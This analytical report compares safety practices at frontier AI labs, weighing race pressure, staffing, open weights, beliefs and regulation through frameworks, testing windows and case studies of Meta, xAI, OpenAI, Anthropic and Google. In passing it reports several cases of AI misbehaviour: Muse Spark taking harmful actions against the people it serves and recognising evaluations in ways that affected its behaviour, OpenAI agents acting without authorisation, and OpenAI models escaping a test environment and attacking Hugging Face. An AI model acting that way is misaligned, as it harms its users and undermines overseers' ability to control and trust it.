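| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | March 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
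| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | "Severe harm", with no figure |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 2026 | Listed outcomes for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, with no figure |

Anthropic's document shows the law's influence most clearly. Its figures match the state laws almost exactly, and it describes how the company will report incidents under Californian and European rules. Anthropic notes that its older voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" for much worse events, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's framework, which predates SB 53, sets its threshold for harm far above the legal one.

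Meta is probably a second case of a lab responding to binding rules. Its April framework gave more detail on how it identifies dangers, and for hacking it sets scores that trigger further testing. Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which closely matches the whistleblower clause in California's law. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, so a lab can reject a voluntary code and still adapt to binding rules.

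The timing of companies' updates is weaker evidence that regulation influenced them. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all revised their frameworks in April 2026, four months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but they were also preparing for much stronger models that spring. xAI updated its framework in August 2025, 18 days after the EU's duties began, but had not updated it again by June 2026, even though California's law had since come into force. OpenAI did not explain how its existing work matched the EU code until 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026).

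The documents are weak, though better than nothing. A lab can satisfy a duty to publish with a document that would never stop it from releasing a model. The institute's reviewers found few numerical thresholds, no truly independent audits and unclear authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers. xAI has set numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but its framework has no procedure for deciding about deployment after a breach and names nobody with the power to decide.

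The EU code addresses this weakness more directly than the American laws do. A signatory with a systemic-risk model has to name the people who oversee, own, monitor and independently check its risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026). The company must give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the Commission enforces this on trailing labs, having a small safety team will cause them legal problems as well as practical ones.

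Legal duties may also replace voluntary ones instead of adding to them. In February 2026, the month after California's law came into force, Anthropic dropped its binding promise to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, and recast that part of its voluntary policy as recommendations for the whole industry. The company cited concern about competitors, and there is no evidence that the law prompted the change. But Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework applies mainly to models available to customers, and the company was still working out how to handle some models used only in-house.

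## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A ranking of labs at one moment can't show which explanation is right, because there are few labs and the possible causes occur together. The Future of Life Institute, for example, graded nine labs. An equation that predicts a lab's grade from six causes has seven numbers to estimate, a weight for each cause and a baseline, so nine grades leave only two to check it against.

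The three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also alike in most relevant ways. All three keep their best models' weights private, employ large safety staffs and have their headquarters in the United States or Britain. If they test more than other labs, the reason could be any of these traits or their lead. The trailing labs vary more, but any two of them differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate one cause.

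A new edition of the index, with nine more grades, adds little information if every lab still has the same owner, chief executive, business model and government. Watching a lab when one of these changes is more useful.

### Race pressure that works through hiring

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab with no close rival would employ 40 evaluators and run 20 tests on each model. Under pressure to catch up, the same lab hires engineers instead, so it has only ten evaluators and runs five tests, 15 fewer per model. A researcher who compared only labs with ten evaluators, to make the comparison fair, would wrongly conclude that race pressure makes no difference, because all of those labs run about five tests whether or not they are racing.

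In this example the safety staff is a mediator. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, warn that holding a mediator fixed blocks the effect the analyst wants to measure. The analyst should instead hold fixed a confounder, a common cause of the two things under study. A rich parent company is a confounder if it speeds up a lab's progress and also pays for its tests.

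Holding staff size fixed can even make race pressure look good for safety. Suppose two labs have ten evaluators each. One has a small team because it is in a close race. The other has no close rival, so its team must be small for another reason, perhaps because its chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary. If he also cancels tests that his evaluators could have run, his lab will test less than the racing lab. A researcher who hasn't measured his opinion would then attribute the racing lab's extra testing to the race.

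Staff size can also be a confounder, since having few people may cause a lab both to fall behind and to lack evaluators. Dates help show whether falling behind caused a team to be small, because it can't have done so if the team was already small beforehand. For labs that were behind from the start, the best substitute is to track their hiring after the race becomes closer or looser.

### Predictions for one change at a time

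The table shows what each explanation predicts for a lab's safety work after a single change, if everything else stays the same.

| Change at the lab | Race pressure | Small staff and budget | Weak models | Open weights | Leaders' beliefs | Home-country rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It catches up with the leaders | Models disagree; more once it is well ahead | Same | More | Same | Same | Same |
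| It gains money | Little change | More | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| It closes its weights | Same | Same | Same | More filters and monitoring | Same | Same |
| Its chief executive changes | Same | Same | Same | Same | Depends on the new chief's view | Same |
| A disclosure law takes effect | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | More |
| A rival is about to release a model | Less testing before launch | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

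News that a rival is about to release a model provides the cleanest test of race pressure, because the lab's money, staff, chief executive and legal duties don't change in the week after the news. A researcher would compare several releases by one lab to see whether testing was shorter when a rival was close behind.

A lab that relies on the marginal-risk argument may also test less, but only once a rival's model is on the market, while a racing lab would cut its tests before the rival's launch in order to release first.

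A lab catching up is the best test of the claim that trailing labs skip tests because their models are weak. If the claim is right, testing should jump when a model nears a danger threshold. Models of AI races differ in their predictions, but in the version where all labs can see each other's ability, a runner-up becomes less careful as the gap closes. More testing as a lab catches up would therefore favour the weak-model explanation, and less would favour race pressure. But a lab that catches up also wins customers and investors, and in Europe its more capable model may fall under stricter rules, so a researcher would have to note which of these changes came first.

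New funding helps tell the explanations apart only if the researcher also looks at how the lab spends it. If a shortage of funds was holding back testing, a good share of the new hires should be evaluators. If competition was the cause, most of the money should go to speeding up development. The best cases to study are those where the funding is unrelated to a successful new model, such as when a larger company buys the lab.

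Labs' responses to a disclosure law are harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the fines are large enough, almost any lab will publish what the law requires, whatever its earlier reason for not publishing. Compliance then shows that the law works, but not that the lab had failed to publish because there was no law. It is more informative if a lab does more than the law requires, for instance by running new tests when it only has to publish a document.

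Changes of chief executive will probably do little to tell the explanations apart. They are rare at companies still run by their founders, and boards often replace a chief executive because something has gone wrong, which may itself change a lab's safety work.

### Slow tests and quick documents

Some safety work delays a release and some doesn't, and the explanations predict that a lab will neglect different kinds. Outside testing is the clearest example of work that can delay a release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests, fix mistakes and rerun the tests, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. But the company has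 to assign staff to oversee them, and a long evaluation can interfere with its release schedule.

Race models predict that a lab in a hurry will cut slow safety work but still publish documents that take only a few days. Secrecy, indifference or a custom of leaving safety to the state should produce the opposite pattern or remove both kinds of work. A secretive lab may test thoroughly and publish nothing, while an indifferent one neither tests thoroughly nor publishes.

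The timing of tests is also useful evidence, because a lab that skips them only to launch sooner could run them the week after launch. SemiAnalysis found few safety results for Chinese models, and most of those came out after launch, as expected if the labs were rushing. Rushing is a poorer explanation for the hundreds of models with no safety disclosure.

This distinction has two weaknesses. In a race that never lets up, staff who postpone a test may move on to the next model and never run the test. A lab may also avoid producing documents for reasons other than lack of time, since a framework can bind it later and critics and regulators can quote a bad test result. Missing documents are therefore evidence against hurry as the explanation, but they don't rule it out.

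### How far one observation moves the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's odds between two explanations. The new odds of the first explanation against the second are the old odds multiplied by the observation's probability under the first, divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a lab published little because of race pressure or because its home country didn't require more. The lab then publishes a safety framework just as a disclosure law takes effect. If the probability of this is 0.8 under the rules explanation and 0.2 under the race explanation, the odds move from even to 4 to 1 in favour of the rules explanation, and its probability rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

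Learning that the lab has a small safety team would barely help to choose between race pressure and the rules as the cause, because both explanations predict it. Say the probability of a small team is 0.9 if race pressure is the cause, since the lab hires engineers instead, and 0.8 if the rules are, since no law requires it to hire evaluators. The probability of the rules explanation then falls only from 50 to 47 per cent.

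The result depends heavily on the 0.2, which assumes that a racing lab would probably ignore the law or publish at some other time. If the law carries large fines, a racing lab would probably comply too. With 0.6 in place of 0.2, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the probability of the rules explanation rises only to 57 per cent.

The same observation is weaker evidence when all six explanations are considered. If each starts at one in six and the framework has a probability of 0.2 under each of the other five, the rules explanation ends at 44 per cent, still less likely than not. Combining evidence from several labs can also overstate the case. If five companies published frameworks near the same deadline, multiplying five ratios of 4 would give odds of 1,024 to 1, but that treats the five decisions as independent. The companies may all have been preparing for stronger models that spring or copying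 one another.

### A study design from structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) separated race pressure from other causes of careless work among scientists who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists compete to publish first, and a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records objective measures of the quality of each structure.

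Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential, meaning the number of citations it was likely to receive given what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 per cent more likely to be part of a race than projects at the 10th. Scientists also finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

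Important proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with federally funded teams whose task is to cover a wide variety of proteins. These teams care less about being first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in journals, against more than 80 per cent for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of the structures would fall equally fast in both groups as a protein's potential rose, but it fell faster among the scientists who were competing.

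The comparison looks at how quality changes with potential in each group, so any constant difference between the groups, such as better equipment, drops out. An AI version would need developers that build similar models but have little stake in being first, perhaps state-backed or nonprofit labs. The researcher would check whether commercial labs cut their testing more than these labs do when a rival gets close. Suitable labs may be scarce, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, builds models that compete with those of companies.

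Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how much competition they expected. Those who expected a lot worked faster and did fewer quality checks. A similar survey of AI staff would be cheap. It could ask them to plan tests for an imaginary model, and randomly tell them that a rival will launch either next week or in six months. It could also vary the budget, the law and the other causes independently, which real companies never do. But what people plan in a survey may differ from what they do under a real deadline, and managers at the most secretive labs might not answer.

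Fernández Domingos and Han ran a race game in which they assigned the level of risk at random, but a player's position depended on earlier choices. A small change, starting randomly chosen players a few steps behind, would show whether being behind makes people reckless.

### How long outsiders get to test

The closest thing to a dataset on testing time is a list by the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It collects public statements about how long outside testers had each model before release. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. These are the entries since September 2024 that give a specific or approximate duration for one tester:

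| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
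| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most severe risks. Only GPT-5 came close, since METR received it four weeks before launch. A short window can prevent an evaluation. The safety group Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

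Testing windows at both companies have shortened since late 2025, as expected if race pressure were the cause. But this trend is weak evidence because the testers change from model to model and do different work. Many models are also missing because nobody disclosed how long their testing lasted.

Press reports describe a longer decline in testing by OpenAI's own staff. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. These figures come from the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) links the change to OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told reporters that the evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 took one week. According to the Sun Journal, this person said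 that was enough time to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

These figures show that hurry affects testing at the leading labs too, which any race explanation has to predict. They can't show whether it affects trailing labs more, because every model on miclchen's list comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it commissioned no independent testing before releasing its flagship, so its figure for outside testing would be zero days, which is compatible with all six explanations.

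### Figures that labs and testers could supply

The number of days between the end of a model's training and its release would be the most direct sign of hurry. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that labs publish two similar durations for each new generation of models. These are the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time taken by an independent review whose contents the reviewers fixed in advance. Trailing labs could publish both without waiting for a law or an agreement.

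Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the clocks, for instance by starting the first one late. They want an outside supervisor to keep the raw logs and record the building time in stages. They also warn that the length of a review doesn't establish its quality. OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity by the company's AI agents in May 2026 but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July, so even a lab with full access can need two months to understand a problem. The stage after training matters most for comparing explanations because it limits the time for final tests, though a lab may also delay a launch because it lacks chips or wants better publicity.

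Another proposal would make the dates harder to fake. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum writer annawang (2026) suggests that a lab send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed period after that, initially ten days, staff could use the model only for safety testing. The aim is to force a pause, but the filing would also create a dated record. Labs that publish their weights would be the easiest to check, because anyone could compute the published file's fingerprint and compare it with the auditor's, as long as the lab filed the weights in the same format.

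Outsiders can already get such dates from a willing lab. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by the day most employees could use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers describe the stages of a release. Google, for example, may test a model internally, give it to trusted testers, and then offer it to a small share of users. Adding a date to each stage would take these companies almost no effort.

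Safety staff numbers over time would show whether a small safety team came before or after a lab fell behind. The Future of Life Institute could ask for them in every edition of its survey, with a fixed definition of who counts. Only Z.ai gave a number this time, so regulators may have to ask instead. The European Commission is well placed to do so, since companies that follow the EU code for their most dangerous models have to give their risk staff adequate resources.

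A count of the tests that labs ran but didn't publish would separate secrecy from neglect. If a lab whose public documents report no tests turned out to have run 30 dangerous-capability tests, a small budget or disbelief in the danger could not easily explain its silence. Outside testers know about some of the unpublished tests at the leading labs. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results fall under a confidentiality agreement, and that some evaluators, including CAISI and UK AISI, prefer to keep certain full findings private. Testers could still report how many tests they ran, when, and for which danger, without revealing the results.

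Fewer people know what safety tests trailing labs have run. If a lab commissions no outside tests, only its own staff and perhaps its regulator know what it ran. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could show how many tests large developers there run, but Chinese labs' unpublished tests would probably be known only to the companies and the Chinese government.

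## Cases that separate the explanations

No lab has changed only one of the six possible causes at a time, but several have changed two or three at known dates, which is enough to weaken some of the explanations.

### Meta, from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta's safety work has grown more than any other trailing lab's. Meta had been releasing open-weight Llama models since February 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Llama 4's model card, from April 2025, covered weapons and hacking in a few paragraphs and gave no scores. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, kept its weights private and announced a new version of its safety framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, is more than 150 pages long.

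Some of its results are unflattering. In a test of whether an AI agent will harm the people it works for, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark independently, found that it recognised evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had seen. In a follow-up, Meta found evidence that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations.

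The Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth in its index, but Meta's grade rose only from D to D+. Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all had a D in the previous edition, so a slight change could reorder them. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer since that edition.

Several other things changed at Meta between the last Llama model and the first Muse model:

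| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its first safety framework |
| April 2025 | Llama 4, with open weights |
| June 2025 | Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, becomes Meta's chief AI officer |
| August 2025 | EU duties for the most capable models begin |
| November 2025 | Yann LeCun, a sceptic about extinction, says he will leave |
| January 2026 | California's disclosure law comes into force |
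| April 2026 | Muse Spark, with closed weights, a second framework and the long safety report |

Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta throughout, and it stayed in California. It always had plenty of money, so a shortage of money can't explain the thin Llama documents. Meta was also behind for most of this time. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) described it as having caught up only in October 2026. Meta therefore did more testing while it was spending heavily to catch up, which is the opposite of what the simplest race explanation predicts.

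Zuckerberg's own beliefs also fit poorly with the growth of Meta's safety reports. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Meta links to from its October model announcement, he expresses surprise that so many AI developers talk of doom, and he treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. Forlini calls him an accelerationist.

The people below him did change. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether a model is ready for release. The chief AI officer must also give the director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk work. Summer Yue, the contact author of the April report, had run the evaluation lab at Scale AI, Wang's old company. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench,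 which the university's researchers built with Scale AI. Meta seems to have gained a testing team when it hired its new AI chief.

This supports the staffing explanation and the view that a lab's safety work depends on where it recruits. But the new laws arrived in the same months, and Meta would have needed people to comply with them. The Llama-to-Muse comparison can't separate the effects of new staff, new legal duties and closed weights.

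### Two smaller changes within the Muse series

Later Muse models allow narrower comparisons. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July, three months after the first version, with the same leaders, laws and closed weights. It was much better at hacking, and Meta opened it to outside developers through API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) carries the launch date and gives these scores, in per cent:

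| Hacking test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |

In April, Meta rated the hacking risk "moderate or lower", partly because the model was so far behind its rivals. In July it could no longer rule out "high" risk, so it added refusals and monitoring designed for hacking requests. This is how a threshold is supposed to work, and it supports the idea that labs with weaker models need fewer safeguards. It gives less support to the idea that they skip tests, because Meta had tested the first Muse Spark at length for hacking when the model was still weak.

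Muse Spark 1.2 comes closest to a case where only the business model changed. Meta launched it with closed weights in August and five days later promised to publish them (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). The weights came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which is the same model according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Opening the weights would not have exempted Meta from the EU's strictest obligations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

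Meta did somewhat more safety work for the open version of Muse Spark than for the closed one, which counts against the idea that open weights make a lab test less. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training for the open version and an evaluation under the company's framework, which the model passed. The model card gave detailed results on the day of release. The full evaluation report was only "available soon", but the report for the first Muse Spark, a closed model, also came out 20 days after the model.

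Meta's safeguards for the closed Muse Spark 1.1 included tracking users' activity over time, which it cannot do when people run Muse Spark Open on their own computers. The open model can run on two Apple desktop machines, so even a small group could use it in private. Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its April tests because it assumed that users had no access to the weights, which is no longer true. If the full report on the open model contains no test of malicious fine-tuning, the business model will have affected the testing after all.

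Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, proprietary and offers it through its API. It introduced the model on 12 October in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for not opening it, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Protecting revenue would also have been a reason.

### xAI's late documents

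xAI's circumstances make thin safety work hard to excuse. It is rich and American, it keeps its best models on its own servers, and its founder warns that AI could destroy humanity. Its record since the Seoul summit is nevertheless poor:

| Date | What xAI did |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Published a draft framework that covered only future models, then released Grok 3 without a system card |
| May 2025 | Missed its own three-month deadline for the final framework |
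| 9 July 2025 | Released Grok 4 without a system card |
| 20 August 2025 | Published the final framework and a card for Grok 4 |
| November 2025 | Released Grok 4.1 with a short card |
| Spring 2026 | Did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, for the first time |

Grok 4 is the most important case. It led Artificial Analysis's general index at release, so xAI could not have thought it too weak to be worth testing. xAI had briefly caught up with the leading labs, yet it published less about its model's dangers than they did about theirs. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for this.

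xAI published the card six weeks after the launch. The delay fits the race explanation better than most of xAI's record does, because a company in a hurry would release the model first and write the card afterwards. But a short card takes only a few days to write if the results exist, and six weeks is long enough to run a modest set of tests from scratch.

Musk's leadership, xAI's wealth and its closed weights didn't change between July and August 2025, so they don't explain why the company published two documents on the same day in August. The EU's duties had begun 18 days earlier, and the criticism was recent. Outside pressure is the most likely cause, though we can't tell from the dates whether the law or the embarrassment mattered more. The documents published under that pressure lacked depth. One of the institute's reviewers later found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including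 weak efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, and the framework did not specify who could stop a release.

Former xAI staff give conflicting accounts of who was responsible. Devin Kim, who worked on training Grok and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, sued xAI in June 2026. He alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Kim's complaint mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, and not Musk. Kim says that Ba opposed safety measures and put rapid progress first. Other former employees had told The Verge in February that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. One of them blamed Musk, saying he sees safety as a form of censorship.

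Kim's account supports the race-pressure explanation, but it also suggests that a founder's fears may have little effect if his deputies don't share them. The Verge's source suggests that Musk may fear extinction and still dislike the ordinary work of making a chatbot refuse requests. Neither account is strong evidence, because Kim is seeking damages, xAI had not responded publicly when Mullick wrote, and The Verge's sources were anonymous. If Kim is right about the date, though, xAI fired one of its most vocal safety advocates within weeks of publishing its framework.

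xAI's fall from fourth to seventh in the index probably overstates any change in its testing. One of the institute's new indicators covers major incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. xAI also lost the chance to add unpublished information when it ignored the survey. It had answered earlier surveys as an independent company, and by the time the institute sent this one, on 20 April 2026, SpaceX owned it. So xAI disclosed less after its finances improved, which is awkward for the budget explanation. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, however, and its lawyers may have discouraged voluntary answers.

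### How the leading labs weakened their pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised in some form to hold back a model that became too dangerous, but by mid-2026 all four had loosened their promises.

| Lab | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards are not ready (September 2023) | Consider a pause, depending partly on competitors (February 2026) |
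| OpenAI | Stop developing any model whose risk stays "critical" after safeguards (December 2023) | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold, or take extra precautions, if safeguards are not ready (May 2024) | Effectively void, according to one of the institute's reviewers (by mid-2026) |
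| Meta | Stop development if a critical risk can't be reduced (February 2025) | "Develop with Mitigations" (April 2026) |

Meta's change is the subtlest. Under the first version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, the company would stop developing a model in the critical category. Under the second, it continues if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Development should still stop without such safeguards, but the default is now to continue.

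The founders still ran or controlled these companies, the companies' home countries hadn't changed, and legal duties were becoming stricter, so beliefs and national rules can't easily explain why the promises became weaker. The race explanation does better because two of the four companies referred to rivals. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, the new policy commits Anthropic to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That condition resembles the result in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions.

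One of the institute's reviewers objected that the conditions invite a race to the bottom if every lab may relax when its competitors do. OpenAI changed its policy ten months before Anthropic and a year before Meta. That order fits the model by Han and colleagues, in which labs copy each other, but it doesn't prove that these labs did.

Another explanation doesn't involve a race. A promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is years away, but it becomes harder to keep once a model is close to the threshold. The leaders' models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, and in 2026 Anthropic had one that could build sophisticated exploits by itself. A monopolist might also have dropped its promise at that point, to avoid losing a year of revenue. Companies have an incentive to blame their rivals whether or not that explanation is true, because it sounds more respectable than protecting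 revenue.

The weakened promises are also weak evidence of what the labs do. After rewriting its policy, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI cancelled a release on safety grounds in September. The case supports the prediction that leading labs cut back under pressure, at least on paper. But cutbacks by the leaders narrow the safety gap, so they can't explain why it existed.

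### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biology and for hacking. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The company reportedly called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

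OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson said the team still existed, and that the leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that different people now handle different dangers, but they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

OpenAI made the change a few weeks after its own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, when we might expect a company worried about catastrophe to strengthen the group responsible for preventing it. If the planned share sale was the reason, the pressure came from investors, and a lab with no close rival could face it too. The episode is therefore weak support for the race explanation.

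The OpenAI case is more useful as a warning that head counts can mislead. A researcher who counted OpenAI's safety staff in June and again in August might have found the same number, even though no single team still had a full view of the risks. Whether that matters will depend on practical questions, such as who would notice if a model's hacking skill made a biological danger worse.

### Anthropic and Google in 2023

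Anthropic and Google were both behind OpenAI in 2023. They are the best historical test of whether a trailing lab must neglect safety.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller. Anthropic used this version of the marginal-risk argument to decide when to release a model, not to justify skipping tests. It let ARC Evals (now METR) check whether an early version of Claude could copy itself and gather resources.

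In July 2023 Anthropic reported that it had spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge. It had roughly 160 employees at the time, according to the New York Times. In September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. OpenAI, the leading lab, published its own three months later.

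Anthropic published a safety framework before OpenAI did, even though it was small and trailing OpenAI. It was certainly competing, since Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in the company six days after the policy came out. The belief explanation fits best, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and hired many people who shared their concerns.

Two things weaken that conclusion. Safety also set Anthropic apart from OpenAI, so the work had commercial value that it would not have had for a company with a different reputation. And the promise to pause was easy to make in 2023, when Claude 2 was far below any dangerous threshold. Anthropic dropped the promise in the year when it might have had to pause.

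Google was richer than OpenAI and had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, but ChatGPT caught it unprepared, and managers declared a "code red". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees had called Bard worse than useless in internal messages, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority.

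Meanwhile, researchers at DeepMind, which Google merged with its other main AI group in April 2023, were working on more extreme risks. In May, they led a paper with people from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* argued for testing models for dangerous capabilities. When Google announced its Gemini models in December, it held back the largest, Ultra, for two months of further checks, including tests by outsiders. It published its results on Gemini's dangerous capabilities in March 2024, after release, and its first framework for managing such risks in May.

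Google's managers, money, country and closed models were the same for Bard and for the DeepMind work. Race pressure seems to have shortened the checks before a product launch, while a group that took extreme risks seriously continued research that didn't delay anything. This is roughly what the race models predict about slow and quick work, and it also suggests that belief played a part.

Anthropic and Google are easy to pick as examples in hindsight because they later reached the front. A fair test would include every company that was behind in 2023, most of which have stopped competing. OpenAI had also just set a high standard with its long system card for GPT-4, and its closest rivals may have felt obliged to match it.

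### IBM and Amazon in Stanford's index

If competing to be first makes labs careless, developers that aren't clearly competing to be first should do better. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by a Stanford-led team, is the only broad comparison that includes such companies. It scores each developer out of 100 for what it discloses about one flagship model. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the index's team prepared the other six (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

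| Developer | Model | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
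| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team |

IBM came first by a wide margin. Like Writer and AI21 Labs, it mostly sells AI to other businesses, and these customers often want to know what data went into a model. Staying out of the race is evidently not enough to make a company open, because Amazon wasn't clearly racing for the front in 2025 either, yet it scored about the same as Google.

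Part of the spread in scores comes from whether companies took part. The seven that reported on themselves averaged 54, and the six that left it to the index's team averaged 25. A company that reports on itself can supply information it has never published elsewhere. Anthropic scored highest of the six that did not report on themselves.

The index doesn't measure the kind of safety testing at issue here, so a company can score highly without ever having tested its models for help with biological weapons. It covers training data, computing power, how people use a model and its effects on society, along with some questions about risk, and it awards points for disclosing a fact whether the fact is good or bad. Amazon scored less than half as much as IBM, but it tested Nova Premier for help with weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and published the results in July 2025. IBM has a much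 better claim than Mistral or DeepSeek that its models are too weak to be dangerous, because Granite 3.3's main language models have at most eight billion parameters.

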